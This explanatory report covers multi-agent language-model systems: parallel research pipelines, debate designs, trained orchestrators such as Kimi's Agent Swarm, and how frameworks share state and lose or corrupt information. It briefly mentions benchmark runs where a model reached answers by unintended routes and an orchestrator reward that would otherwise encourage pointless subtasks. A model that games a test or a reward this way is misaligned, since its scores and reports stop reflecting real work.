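# Chains of Language-Model Agents: Parallel Research, Debate, and How They Lose Information or Spread Errors

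## Why give one task to several language-model agents?

A language-model multi-agent system is software in which several language models, or several copies of one model, each handle part of a task and pass text to one another. Developers use such systems to research questions on the web, write software and analyse markets. In some systems, agents study different parts of a question in parallel, and another agent merges their findings into one answer. In others, two agents argue for opposing answers and a third judges between them.

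### From a language model to an agent

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections of varying strength. Developers train it instead of writing rules for it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that they run the network on very large amounts of data, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections when the network makes mistakes. A language model learns to predict the next piece of text from the text before it. The actual next piece serves as the correct answer, so nobody has to label examples by hand, as van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues note in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Developers then refine the model with selected examples and with rewards for desirable outputs. In use, the model produces its reply one piece at a time, and many recent models write out intermediate reasoning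 before they answer.

These pieces are called tokens. A token can be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark. In English, 100 tokens come to about 75 words, according to OpenAI's help page *Understanding and counting tokens*.

The context window is the maximum amount of text, counted in tokens, that a model can take into account at one time, including its own reply. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the specification of one of the company's 2026 models, gives a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000, or roughly 690,000 English words, can be input. The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the surrounding software must send the relevant earlier text again each time. *Context windows*, a technical guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, warns that accuracy and recall fall as the number of tokens grows, an effect called "context rot".

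On its own, a language model produces only text. A tool is a program, such as a web search, document reader or code interpreter, that other software runs at the model's request. The model writes the request in an agreed format, and the software runs the tool and adds the result to the context window for the next call. Van Duijn and colleagues call this surrounding software the harness.

An agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing an action such as a search, reading the result and deciding what to do next. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* separates agents from workflows, in which code written in advance fixes the order of the steps. Many systems mix the two, with a fixed overall plan and agents at some steps. An agent's actions can include "delegating tasks to other agents", which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists in its definition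 of an AI agent, beside creating files and acting on the web.

From here on, this report uses an invented example in which a town asks whether to replace its diesel buses with electric ones. All findings about the town and its buses are also invented.

A single agent could handle the whole question. It starts with the question, general instructions and descriptions of its tools. The model drafts a plan and requests a search for the purchase price of electric buses. The harness runs the search and adds the results to the context. The model picks a promising document, requests its full text, notes the price and moves on to the buses' range in winter. The loop ends when the model writes an answer instead of another tool request, or the harness reaches a limit, such as a maximum number of steps.

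Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, a survey of multi-agent systems, set this loop out in symbols. At step *t* the agent receives an observation *x*ₜ and holds a memory *m*ₜ. It retrieves what is relevant from the memory, reasons, plans and selects an action *u*ₜ, and a tool returns a result *o*ₜ. The memory then changes:

*m*ₜ₊₁ = ψ(*m*ₜ, *h*ₜ), where *h*ₜ = (*x*ₜ, *u*ₜ, *o*ₜ)

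Here ψ stands for the updating rule the designers chose. In the simplest agent, it appends everything to the context, which works until the window fills up. According to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*, the company's chat application then summarises the earlier messages to make room, and the model continues from the summary. So even a single agent can lose a detail between reading it and writing its answer.

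### What several agents offer

The simplest reason to use several agents is that the reading may not fit in one agent's context window. Anthropic equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, so a million-token window holds around 2,500. Price lists, range trials, studies of the local power grid and reports from other towns could exceed that. Four agents, each with its own window, can read four times as much and return a page each.

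Most questions do not fill a window of that size, and the bus question might not. Splitting the task can still help by keeping irrelevant text away from the agent that has to reason. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* gives the example of a customer-support agent that looks up an order while diagnosing a technical fault. The lookup adds more than 2,000 tokens of order history to the agent's context, most of it useless for the diagnosis. If a separate agent does the lookup, the support agent receives only the 50 to 100 tokens it needs. Anthropic recommends the split where a subtask produces more than about 1,000 tokens, mostly irrelevant to the main task, and where there are clear criteria for what to extract. The second condition is harder to meet, because the lookup agent has to select what matters and the support agent never sees what was left out.

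Agents can also work at the same time, which can make them faster than a single agent but doesn't always. If each of the four parts of the bus question takes ten minutes, one agent needs forty minutes, while four agents that start together need ten, plus the time to divide the work and merge the results. But Anthropic says multi-agent systems use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on an equivalent task, because each agent needs its own context, the agents exchange messages, and results need summarising at each transfer. This extra computation often makes them slower overall than one agent. Anthropic therefore presents thoroughness as the main benefit of parallel work, and speed as secondary.

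The remaining reason to use several agents is to get a second view of an answer. Researchers have built several methods in which a model criticises and revises its own output. Van Duijn and colleagues challenge these methods by asking why the model did not give the better answer in the first place. They also cite a reproducibility study in which such self-correction did no better than sampling several chains of reasoning and combining the answers.

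A separate agent at least starts without the first one's reasoning in its context. Designers can use this by running the same task several times and taking a vote. In Anthropic's example, several differently worded prompts each check a piece of code for security flaws. Designers can also add a verifier, an agent that receives the finished work, the criteria it must meet and the tools to test it. Anthropic describes a typical failure in which the verifier runs one or two tests, sees them pass and approves the work, and it advises developers to explicitly require the complete set of tests.

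A second agent's view is only partly independent when all the agents run on the same model. Qi and colleagues observe that such agents differ mainly in their instructions and have similar abilities. Two copies of a model can misread a table in the same way and therefore agree, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two people who checked the table separately.

Anthropic's guide gives specialisation as another reason. An agent with 20 or more tools often has trouble choosing the right one, and splitting the tools among several agents leaves each with only a few. Anthropic also warns that some teams spent months building elaborate systems, then got equivalent results from one agent with better instructions.

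### Fan-out and debate

Most of the systems that follow from these reasons have one of two shapes, or a combination of them.

```
Fan-out and synthesis

                            ┌─> worker: cost ─────────┐
                            ├─> worker: winter range ─┤
question ──> orchestrator ──┤                         ├──> synthesis ──> answer
                            ├─> worker: power grid ───┤
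                            └─> worker: other towns ──┘


Debate and verdict

            ┌─> advocate: replace the buses ─┐
question ───┤         (turn by turn)         ├──> judge ──> verdict
            └─> advocate: keep the diesels ──┘
```

The upper shape starts with an orchestrator, the agent or program that divides the task, assigns the parts and collects the results. Each part goes to a worker with a written instruction, called a brief. Sending the parts to several workers that run at the same time is called fan-out. One agent then merges the workers' outputs into a single answer, a step called synthesis. The orchestrator need not know the parts in advance. In the version that Anthropic calls orchestrator-workers, a model decides on them after reading the question. *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes Anthropic's Research feature, which has this shape.

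In the invented town, the orchestrator assigns one worker each to cost, winter range, the power grid and the experience of other towns. The winter-range worker finds measurements from a bus operator in a cold region, where range falls by 30% in winter. The cost worker needs to know how far a bus can travel in a day to work out how many the town must buy, so it finds its own range figure in a maker's brochure, where the winter loss is given as 5%. The grid worker reaches its time limit and returns nothing. The fourth worker reports on towns that have already switched.

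The difference between the two range figures could change the town's decision. Suppose an electric bus covers 250 km on a mild day and the longest daily route is 200 km. A 5% loss leaves about 238 km, which is enough, but a 30% loss leaves 175 km, and the town would have to buy extra buses or charge them during the day. The two workers ran at the same time and had no contact, so neither could notice the disagreement. Only the agent that writes the synthesis receives both figures, and only if both workers reported them.

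In the lower shape, two agents argue opposing sides of one question. They take turns responding to each other, and a judge reads the exchange and decides. This is advocate debate, in which the designer assigns the positions. In peer debate, several agents answer the same question without assigned sides, then read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds. In the town's advocate debate, one agent argues for replacing the buses and the other for keeping the diesels. The advocate for the diesels has a reason to challenge the brochure's 5% figure, whereas an agent writing a neutral summary might repeat it without comment.

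A designer can combine parallel research with debate by placing the debate after the research. *TradingAgents* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) does this in a simulated trading firm. Four analyst agents gather material on a company at the same time: one reads its financial statements, one reads social media, one reads the news, and one calculates indicators from its share price. Each writes a structured report into a shared record. Two researcher agents, one optimistic about the share and one pessimistic, consult those reports and debate for a set number of rounds. A facilitator agent then reviews the debate, selects the view that prevailed, and adds it to the record. A trader agent uses that view to decide whether to buy or sell. Other agents discuss the risk of the trade before a final agent approves it.

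In the bus example, the same design would pass the four workers' reports to the two advocates. The advocates could expose a weak figure in those reports, but they would struggle to supply a missing one. The grid worker returned nothing, so neither advocate would have evidence on whether the town's power supply could charge a fleet overnight, unless the designer had also given them search tools and one of them noticed the gap.

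### Lost information and wrong information

Each arrow in the diagrams is a handoff, where one agent's output becomes another agent's input. Qi and colleagues describe a message between agents as depending on all of the sender's own history and any shared material it can see at that moment. The receiver gets the message but not the history behind it. For example, the agent writing the synthesis may see three paragraphs from a worker that read forty documents.

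The agents can therefore lose information. The grid worker's part of the question is missing altogether. The 30% figure could also disappear later, if the winter-range worker reports only that "range falls in cold weather", or if the agent writing the synthesis omits it to save space. Xiao and colleagues compare long exchanges between agents to the game of telephone, in which a message changes as players pass it on.

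Agents can also pass on wrong information intact. If the brochure's 5% is wrong for this town's winters, the cost worker uses it to calculate too small a fleet, the synthesis repeats the total, and the town receives a precise but wrong budget, even though every handoff worked as intended. Qi and colleagues associate this danger chiefly with agents that work in sequence, where an early mistake can cascade through the later steps. For agents that work in parallel, the difficulty they see is reconciling conflicting outputs.

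Someone checking the town's answer would have to look for these two faults in different ways. The wrong figure appears in the budget, so a reader can trace it to a sales brochure. The missing grid study leaves nothing in the answer to trace, so the reader has to compare the answer with what the workers were asked to find. Fixing one fault doesn't necessarily help with the other. Longer reports from the workers would preserve more detail but also pass on more mistakes. A strict filter on doubtful claims would stop some mistakes, but it might also remove the 30%, which looks doubtful next to a manufacturer's published figure.

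## How does a parallel research pipeline work, from the question to the report?

In June 2025, Anthropic described how its Research feature turns a question into a report and what mistakes early versions made. Anthropic calls the orchestrator the lead agent. In its tests, the lead agent ran on Claude Opus 4 and the workers ran on the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.

```
question ──> lead agent ──> plan, saved to memory
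                 │
                 v
      ┌──────> briefs ──> 3 to 5 workers ──> findings
      │                                         │
      │                                         v
      └──────── more research needed <────── lead agent

│

│ enough found

v
              report with citations <──── citation agent
```

### The plan and the briefs

The lead agent starts by reasoning in writing about how complex the question is, which tools suit it, how many workers it needs and what each should do. It then saves this plan to memory, meaning storage outside its context window. The system cut the context short once it passed 200,000 tokens, so a plan kept only there could have been lost.

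Next, the lead agent writes a brief for each worker. Anthropic found that a brief needs an objective, an output format, guidance on which tools and sources to use, and clear limits to the task. Its early lead agents wrote much shorter briefs, such as "research the semiconductor shortage". This didn't specify which part of the topic to cover, so one worker investigated the car industry's chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025.

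In the town's case, "research electric bus range" would leave just as much room for guessing. A fuller brief for the winter-range worker might read:

> Find out how much range battery-electric city buses lose in winter, in places where the average January temperature is below freezing. Rely on measurements by bus operators or universities, and use manufacturers' brochures only for comparison. For each figure, give the temperature, the bus model, the type of heating and the source. Leave purchase prices and charging equipment to the other workers.

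The temperature and source would give the lead agent some basis for preferring the measured 30% loss to the brochure's 5%. The last sentence prevents duplicated work, but it also means that a worker that finds an excellent study of bus prices must ignore it.

The cost worker's brief is harder to write because the size of the fleet depends on a range figure that another worker is still looking for. The lead agent could postpone the cost calculation to a second round, or ask for the cost at several ranges.

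Anthropic also had to tell the lead agent how much effort a question deserves. Early versions sometimes started 50 workers for a simple query, or kept searching for sources that did not exist. The company therefore wrote rules into the lead agent's instructions:

| Question | Agents | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Simple fact | 1 | 3–10 |
| Direct comparison | 2–4 workers | 10–15 each |
| Complex research | more than 10 workers, with clearly divided responsibilities | no figure given |

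If the lead agent treated the bus question as a comparison between diesel and electric, four workers would make 40 to 60 tool calls in total.

### Searching, waiting and merging

The lead agent usually starts three to five workers at once. Each worker can use three or more tools at the same time, and after each search result it assesses how good the source is and what is still missing. Running workers and tools in parallel cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions. That comparison was with Anthropic's own early agents, which searched one step at a time, so it doesn't contradict Anthropic's warning that multi-agent systems are often slower than a single agent.

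Anthropic corrected two problems with how the agents searched. The agents tended to write long, specific queries that returned few results, so Anthropic instructed them to start with short, broad queries and then narrow them. Human testers noticed that the agents also chose content farms, which mass-produce articles to rank highly in search engines, over academic papers and personal blogs that ranked lower. Anthropic then added advice on source quality to the agents' instructions.

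The lead agent waits for every worker in a group to finish before it continues. This makes the work easier to coordinate, but the lead agent can't correct workers while they run. Suppose the winter-range worker finds the 30% loss after two minutes. The lead agent cannot see this yet, so it cannot warn the cost worker, which is still using the brochure's 5%. If the grid worker then spends twenty minutes on a slow website, the lead agent must wait to use the three finished reports. Anthropic expected to move eventually to a system in which agents start and guide workers while others are still running. It had not yet done so because such a system makes it harder to coordinate results, keep stored information consistent and contain errors.

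Once all the reports are in, the lead agent merges them and decides whether it needs more research. It can start new workers or change its strategy. In the bus example, it could notice that no worker has reported on the power grid and send one to study it. It could also send one to settle the disagreement about winter range. The missing grid study should be easier to spot than the disagreement, since the saved plan lists it.

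When the lead agent decides that no more work is needed, the system passes the report and the documents to a citation agent, which finds the passages that support the report's claims and adds citations. The user then receives the report. Because the citation agent works on a finished text, it can do little to change which evidence the report uses. For example, if the report contains the brochure's 5% figure, an accurate citation will point to the brochure.

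### What Anthropic measured

On Anthropic's internal test of research questions, a team of Sonnet 4 workers led by Opus 4 outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. Anthropic did not publish the two scores or the number of questions. If 90.2% is the relative increase in score, the single agent got at most about 53% of the available marks, because anything higher would put the team above 100%.

The advantage was greatest on questions that divide into many independent searches. In Anthropic's example, the task was to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The team split the job among its workers and found the answers, while the single agent searched step by step and failed. Few questions divide so neatly, and the bus question does not, because its cost calculation depends on range.

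The team also used more tokens. Anthropic's agents typically use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and its multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many, so a team typically uses nearly four times as many as a single agent.

Anthropic examined how token use affects performance on BrowseComp, a test in which agents look for hard-to-find information on the web. Token use alone explained 80% of the variance in scores, a measure of how widely they spread around their average. Token use, the number of tool calls and the choice of model together explained 95%. Anthropic sees this as support for its design, because separate context windows let a system use more tokens on one question.

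However, the 80% figure doesn't show how much of the team's gain comes from dividing the work and how much from using more tokens. A single agent with four times the token budget might have done equally well. Or it might have wasted the extra tokens on an overfull context, in which case dividing the work is what made them useful. Only a comparison at equal token budgets can separate these explanations. A better model can also improve results, and Anthropic gained more by moving from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 than by doubling the older model's token budget.

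Later results on BrowseComp show a much smaller gap between one agent and several. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports 83.73% for the best single-agent setup and 86.57% for several agents, after correcting both figures for runs where the model reached answers by unintended routes. The 90.2% figure came from a different test and a weaker model. Here, a single agent already answers about five in six questions correctly, which leaves a team little room to improve.

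### Kimi K2.5, a trained orchestrator

Anthropic taught its lead agent to delegate by giving it better instructions, while Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, trained a model to delegate. *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) describes the resulting system, called Agent Swarm.

The orchestrator has tools for searching, browsing and running code, and two more for delegation. One creates a worker with a name and standing instructions about its role, abilities and limits. The other sends a named worker a task, so the orchestrator can give the same worker new tasks without rewriting those instructions. The orchestrator can launch many workers at once. Each works in its own context and returns a single message when it finishes.

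In one demonstration, the orchestrator received 32 recordings of a video game, 24 hours in all, and a request for a web page with a timeline of events and the moments when the player's level rose. It listed the files and started 32 workers, one for each recording. Each brief named the recording and the file in which to save the analysis. The workers extracted still images, saved their analyses and replied with short summaries. The orchestrator read the saved files, chose the best scenes and started nine more workers to cut clips, giving exact start and end times in their briefs. Then it built the page. The workers passed on their detailed findings through files, a form of shared state, so their messages could stay short.

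The Kimi Team trained the orchestrator by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, receives a numerical reward for each attempt and becomes more likely to repeat choices that earned a high one. The workers were copies of earlier versions of the model and stayed unchanged during training. If the team had trained the workers too, it would have been hard to tell whether a wrong final answer came from the plan or from one worker's search, and a correct answer could have rewarded a worker that had made a mistake. With the workers fixed, training changes only how the orchestrator delegates.

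The reward for an attempt has three parts:

*r* = λ₁ · *r*(parallel) + λ₂ · *r*(finish) + *r*(performance)

The last term rewards the quality of the final result. The term *r*(parallel) rewards the orchestrator for starting workers, since otherwise it tends to settle into using one agent for everything. That reward alone would encourage it to give workers pointless tasks, so *r*(finish) rewards subtasks that workers complete. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero during training, so by the end only the quality of the final result is rewarded.

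The team also limited the length of each attempt, using a measure called critical steps. It divides a run into stages. In stage *t* the orchestrator takes some steps itself, usually one, and may start a group of workers. Only the slowest worker in the group counts:

critical steps = Σₜ ( *S*(main, *t*) + maxᵢ *S*(worker *i*, *t*) )

Suppose the town's orchestrator takes one step to start four workers, which need 12, 18, 20 and 50 steps. The agents take 101 steps in total, but only 51 are critical, the orchestrator's one and the slowest worker's 50. If the orchestrator splits the 50-step grid study evenly between two workers, the total stays at 101 and the critical steps fall to 26. Another worker that spends 15 steps repeating someone else's search would leave the critical steps unchanged. Dividing the work more evenly therefore lowers the number of critical steps, but duplicated work raises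 it only if the slowest worker ends up taking more steps.

For training, the team wrote tasks too large for one agent to finish within the step limit, such as searches across many independent sources. The tasks included no instruction for the orchestrator to work in parallel.

The Kimi Team compared Agent Swarm with a single K2.5 agent on three tests. WideSearch requires agents to collect many items of information. Its score combines how many of the required items they find with how many of the items they collect are correct. The team's own Swarm Bench includes downloading in bulk, reading more than 100 documents and writing more than 100,000 words.

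| Test | Single agent | Agent Swarm | Step limit, orchestrator | Step limit, each worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6% | 78.4% | 15 | 100 |
| WideSearch | 72.7% | 79.0% | 100 | 100 |
| Swarm Bench | 41.6% | 58.3% | 100 | 50 |

Much of Agent Swarm's 17.8-point gain on BrowseComp comes from a baseline in which the single agent automatically failed any question that overran its context window of 256,000 tokens. When the single agent could instead discard its history and continue, its score rose to 74.9%. That reduced Agent Swarm's lead to 3.5 points, close to the gap of just under three points for Claude Opus 4.6.

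Agent Swarm reached a given score on WideSearch 3 to 4.5 times faster than the single agent, with the largest time saving at the highest score. The product's help page, Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm*, gives a general speed-up of about 4.5 times. However, a swarm task costs users several times as many credits as an ordinary agent task, according to Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm Capabilities*.

Moonshot has since enlarged the system to 300 simultaneous workers and more than 4,000 tool calls per task with Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026. Agent Swarm later moved to Kimi K3. A survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), treats the 300-worker figure as a description of deployment only. The published evidence on training covers K2.5, with up to 100 workers. Moonshot has not released the full algorithm, which limits how far others can reproduce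 the result.

Running more workers at once does not guarantee a faster answer, because needless waiting and repeated work can cancel the time saved. *SwarmBench* (2026) measures the average number of workers each orchestrator model runs at once and the resulting speedup, which is the time the same work would take in sequence divided by the time it actually took. Kimi K2.5 ran the most workers at once but achieved no greater speedup than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer.

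### Other designs of 2026

Some trained orchestrators take cost into account directly. In *E³-Orch* (2026), the workers again stay fixed, but the reward falls as the cost of a run rises and also depends on whether the plan is complete and feasible. This orchestrator sets milestones, records which tasks depend on which, and replans after results arrive. Such a plan would put the town's winter-range study before its fleet calculation.

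*AOrchestra* (2026) adds the choice of model to the brief, alongside the instruction, context and tools, so the orchestrator can give easy tasks to a cheaper model. Training the orchestrator on examples of good delegation improved its first-attempt success by 11.51% on GAIA, a test of general assistants. In a separate test, examples in the prompt taught it to consider cost when choosing models, which raised success by 3.03% and cut the average cost by 18.5%.

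The trained orchestrator in *MAS-Orchestra* (2026) created more workers for more complex tasks and divided the work in a way that largely matched the tasks' structure. This did not necessarily produce better results than a single agent.

OpenAI's developer tools address the problem of waiting by letting the main agent send messages to workers, give them more to do, or interrupt them without deleting their context. If the winter-range worker reported its 30% figure early, the main agent could pass it to the cost worker before the cost worker finished its calculation. Workers can also start other workers. By default, only three run at once, and OpenAI recommends that setting for most jobs. It advises using one agent when each step depends on the one before, when the task is short, or when several agents would be changing the same material.

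A related OpenAI product for running agents uses six workers by default, and they share one set of files. OpenAI warns developers that a completed "wait" action does not mean the worker has finished its task. A program that doesn't check whether the worker has finished could start writing the town's report before the grid study is done.

Anthropic has also tested a setup in which the lead agent does not have to wait for its workers. The newsletter Natural20, citing the company's system card for Claude Mythos 5, reports that this setup scored 93.3% on BrowseComp, higher than any single-agent version, and that multi-agent setups gave the best scores for the time they took. For outside developers, Anthropic's *Multiagent sessions* describes a more fixed design, in which the developer lists in advance the agents that a coordinator may call. One suggested use is to pass the hardest subtasks to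 a more capable model.

Other products let the user guide the research. Google's *Gemini Deep Research agent* comes in a fast version and a more thorough one called Max. A developer can switch on collaborative planning, which makes the agent return a proposed plan before it starts work. The user can then change or approve the plan, according to the Portuguese edition of Google's guide, *Agente Deep Research do Gemini*. A town official who knew that the bus depot had a weak grid connection could add that to the plan before any worker started. OpenAI's research product lets users intervene later. Since February 2026, they have been able to restrict searches to trusted sites, follow a run as it happens and interrupt it with new instructions or sources, according to OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025).

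Researchers are also experimenting with the synthesis itself. Normally the agent that writes it receives the workers' reports as one long text, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Direct Latent-Space Synthesis for Parallel Branches in LLM-Agent Workflows*, write as:

*x* = *u* ∘ *z*₁ ∘ … ∘ *z*ₘ

Here *u* is the instruction for the synthesis, *z*₁ to *z*ₘ are the outputs of the *m* workers, and ∘ means "followed by". The model has to process all of this text before it can write anything, even though the workers already processed their outputs while writing them. A language model stores the results of this processing in a key-value cache.

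Liu and colleagues let the agent that writes the synthesis use the workers' caches directly. They adjust the stored positions so all the reports begin at the same point instead of following one another, and they train small additional components to read the combined caches. On nine sets of tasks, including mathematics, coding and database diagnosis, the method matched or beat ordinary synthesis on seven and came close on the other two, and it produced its first token 2.5 to 11 times sooner. All the agents must use the same underlying model. The synthesizing agent receives caches only for what the workers wrote, not for the documents they read, so a finding that a worker leaves out of its report can still be lost.

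## How do agents pass information and share state?

Agents in a pipeline exchange text or stored data, and the developer decides how much of one agent's work the next agent can see. Developers often accept the default of their framework, the software library that runs the agents. LangChain's LangGraph, Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) and OpenAI's Agents SDK have different defaults.

### Four ways to connect agents

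One agent can call another as it would call a search tool, sending a brief and getting back only a final message. According to LangChain, workers built with its tools start with a clean context by default, with no memory of earlier calls, and the lead agent receives the result without the dozens of tool calls behind it. If the winter-range worker's message omits the temperature at which buses lost 30% of their range, the lead agent has to ask again, and a worker with no memory of the first call has to repeat the search.

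A second option is to pass on the whole conversation. OpenAI uses "handoff" narrowly, to mean that one agent turns the conversation over to another. By default, the new agent sees everything that came before, according to OpenAI's *Handoffs*. A developer can add a filter that removes, for example, all tool calls. Version 0.6.0 of OpenAI's Agents SDK collapsed the earlier conversation automatically, and version 0.7.0 made that optional, according to the release note *pypi openai-agents 0.7.0*. A program that relies on the default can therefore pass on different text after an upgrade.

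When one agent transfers control to another, ADK also passes on the caller's full context, unless the developer switches this off. Lin (2025), in *Architecting efficient context-aware multi-agent framework for production*, warns that if every agent does this, the number of tokens rises sharply and irrelevant history confuses the later agents. A new agent can also mistake its predecessor's actions for its own, because chat models label each message as coming from the user or the assistant, with no label for a second assistant. ADK therefore rewrites the earlier messages as background and notes which agent wrote them. Anthropic found that its early research agents also distracted one another with excessive updates while they were working.

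The third option is a shared record with named fields. In Google's ADK example, *Parallel template workflow agent*, three research agents each store a short summary in their own field. The merging agent's instructions contain placeholders, which ADK replaces with the three summaries before it calls the model. Agents may still receive the conversation as well as the record. In the forum thread *Is there a configuration to prevent ADK from sending previous agent output*, a developer found that ADK also sent earlier agents' outputs as chat history, and that Google considered this intentional. The developer had to add code to clear the history.

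Finally, agents can store long material in shared files and refer to it in their messages, as Kimi's workers did with their video analyses. ADK gives each file a name and a version number. An agent sees only the name and a summary until it asks for the contents, which ADK removes from the context after use. Google's *Data handling for agent workflows* likewise tells developers to keep large data out of the shared record. With shared files, the agent writing the town's report could open the winter-range study instead of relying on the worker's message, but it would do so only if the file's name or summary gave it a reason to look.

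| Framework | When one agent calls another as a tool | When one agent turns the task over to another |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph and LangChain | The worker starts with a clean context and returns its result | The developer chooses which messages to pass on |
| ADK | The worker gets its instructions and any files it needs, without the history | The new agent gets the caller's full context |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | The caller keeps control of the reply | The new agent gets the whole conversation |

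The LangGraph entry in the last column applies when the agents are separate graphs. LangChain warns that a poor choice there leaves agents with a malformed history or an overfull context. The OpenAI entry in the middle column comes from the company's *Orchestration and handoffs*.

### When two workers write to the same field

Suppose the town's winter-range worker and cost worker both store their figures for the loss of range in one field of a shared record:

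```
range_loss = empty

at the same time:
    winter worker writes  "30%, bus operator"
    cost worker writes    "5%, brochure"

afterwards, the synthesis agent reads range_loss:
    if the framework raises an error     -> the run stops first
    if it keeps the last write           -> one figure, depending on timing
    if it appends                        -> both figures
```

An error is inconvenient, but the developer learns about the collision. Keeping only the last write is the most dangerous rule, because the town may get a budget based on 30% in one run and 5% in the next, with no record in either run that a second figure existed. Appending keeps both figures, but the synthesis agent still has to notice that they disagree.

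LangGraph can produce any of these results. It divides a run into steps, and agents that run in parallel share a step. Each field can have a reducer, a function *f* that combines the current value with an update:

new value = *f*(current value, update)

LangChain explains that the default is *f*(*a*, *b*) = *b*, so a later step's value overwrites an earlier one. If two agents write to such a field in the same step, LangGraph raises an error because it has no rule for choosing which value to keep. LangChain's *INVALID CONCURRENT GRAPH UPDATE* recommends defining a reducer to fix this. One that appends, *f*(*a*, *b*) = *a* + *b*, keeps both range figures. A reducer that returns only the newest value would also clear the error, but it would lose one of the figures.

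If a field appends updates and a worker tries to withdraw a figure by returning an empty list, LangGraph adds nothing and the old figure stays. The developer has to use a separate command to overwrite it. Retries can also create duplicates outside the record. When LangGraph retries an interrupted step, it starts from the beginning, so a worker that had already added a line to an external spreadsheet may add it again.

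In ADK, parallel agents write to the same session state. Google's *Multi-Agent Systems in ADK* and *Developer’s guide to multi-agent patterns in ADK* both recommend giving each agent a separate field to avoid race conditions, where the result depends on which agent writes first. Google's example describes parallel agents as not automatically sharing state. A developer could easily misread this as full isolation and give two agents the same field by mistake.

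Newer versions of ADK have a safer option called a join node, which waits for all the parallel workers and passes their collected outputs to the next step. In the Go version, it labels each output with the worker's name, so the 30% and the 5% would arrive separately. But if the grid worker returned nothing, the join node would wait forever and the run would stop. Google's *Build graph routes for agent workflows* therefore tells developers to make every worker produce a fallback output. A fallback such as "no grid data found" would let the run continue and record the gap, which an empty output would make easy to miss.

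### Working from a stale copy

Two agents can also lose work without writing at the same moment. Suppose the town's workers share a draft budget, and each one saves the whole document after changing it:

```
budget:                40 buses, no driver training

cost worker            reads the budget
other-towns worker     reads the budget
cost worker            saves: 52 buses, no driver training
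other-towns worker     saves: 40 buses, driver training
```

The cost worker had raised the fleet to 52 buses because of the winter figures. The other-towns worker then added driver training to its older copy and unintentionally restored the figure of 40. Each change was sensible, and the final document looks complete. A developer describes the same sequence in the forum post *Are people hitting race conditions in multi-agent LangChain setups?*, where agents editing shared code or a task list silently erased part of each other's work. tianpan.co's *When Two Agents Share a Tool* (2026) observes that such a fault looks like one agent's mistake because the output is valid and the software reports no error.

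A stale copy can cause errors even when no worker's update is lost. If the cost worker reads the brochure's 5% from the record and the winter-range worker replaces it with 30% a minute later, the cost worker may finish its calculation with the old figure. Separate fields would not prevent this.

Databases have long dealt with the first problem by giving each document a version number and rejecting a save if that number has changed since the agent read the document. The other-towns worker would then have to read the new budget and add driver training to it. To catch the second problem, the cost worker would also have to record which version of the range figure it used, so that the orchestrator could check that this version was still current before accepting the budget.

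### The shared record in TradingAgents

TradingAgents, the simulated trading firm of Xiao and colleagues, uses a shared record to carry research into a debate. Their code, released in 2025 and built on LangGraph, stores roughly the following, with simplified names:

```
company and date
market report         from the share-price analyst
sentiment report      from the social-media analyst
news report           from the news analyst
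fundamentals report   from the financial-statements analyst
debate                transcript, latest argument, number of turns
investment plan       from the facilitator, after the debate
trading plan          from the trader
final decision        after the discussion of risk
```

The paper describes the four analysts as working at the same time, but the 2025 code runs them one after another. Each analyst calls its tools until it can write its report. The program then clears the conversation, including the search results behind the report, and starts the next analyst. The report itself remains in the record.

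In the debate that follows, each researcher's prompt contains the four reports, the debate so far and the opponent's latest argument, so both sides argue from the same evidence. The debate ends when a counter in the record reaches the set number of turns.

Only one agent runs at a time and each analyst has its own field, so the analysts cannot overwrite one another's reports. A developer who wanted to save time by running the analysts in parallel could keep those fields, but would have to handle the conversation more carefully, because all four analysts add their tool calls to the same list of messages. The first to finish would trigger a clearing step that could delete messages the others were still using.

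### When messages arrive late, damaged or not at all

So far the messages themselves have arrived intact. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, examined what happens when they don't. In more than 29,000 runs, they used 100 tasks from five sources: three simulated websites (a shop, its administration pages and a forum), repairs to real software from the test SWE-bench, and office work from TheAgentCompany. The agents ran on three models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and two sizes of Qwen, in three layouts:

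```
Sequential:     planner ──> worker ──> verifier ──> decision

Flat:           planner ──> worker ──> verifier ──> decision
                              │                        ^
                              └────────────────────────┘

Hierarchical:   supervisor ──> worker ──> supervisor
```

The flat layout is the sequential one with an extra path that carries the worker's evidence straight to the deciding agent. In the hierarchical layout, the supervisor assigns the work and checks the result.

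A program intercepted messages before the receiver read them. Depending on the run, it removed a message, delayed it past a deadline, deleted part of it, changed its meaning or replaced it with an old one. It did not alter the models' own reasoning. In the main experiment, 15,882 faults reached their target, and 80.2% of those runs failed.

That figure measures how much harm a fault does once it reaches an agent, not how often faults occur in ordinary use. In a separate set of 3,600 runs, Zhou and colleagues disturbed the underlying network instead, and 36.0% of those runs showed no symptom in the agents. The definition of failure is also strict, since for some tasks a correct answer counted as a failure if it arrived without the expected evidence.

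Of the failures, 8,335 had records complete enough to show whether anything had signalled the fault at the time. In 20.7% of them nothing had, which makes them silent failures. The share depended heavily on the kind of fault:

| Fault | Share of failures that were silent |
|---|---|
| Part of the message missing | 76.2% |
| Meaning changed | 26.3% |
| Old message delivered again | 10.0% |
| Request to the worker lost | 2.3% |
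| Evidence lost or past its deadline | 0% |

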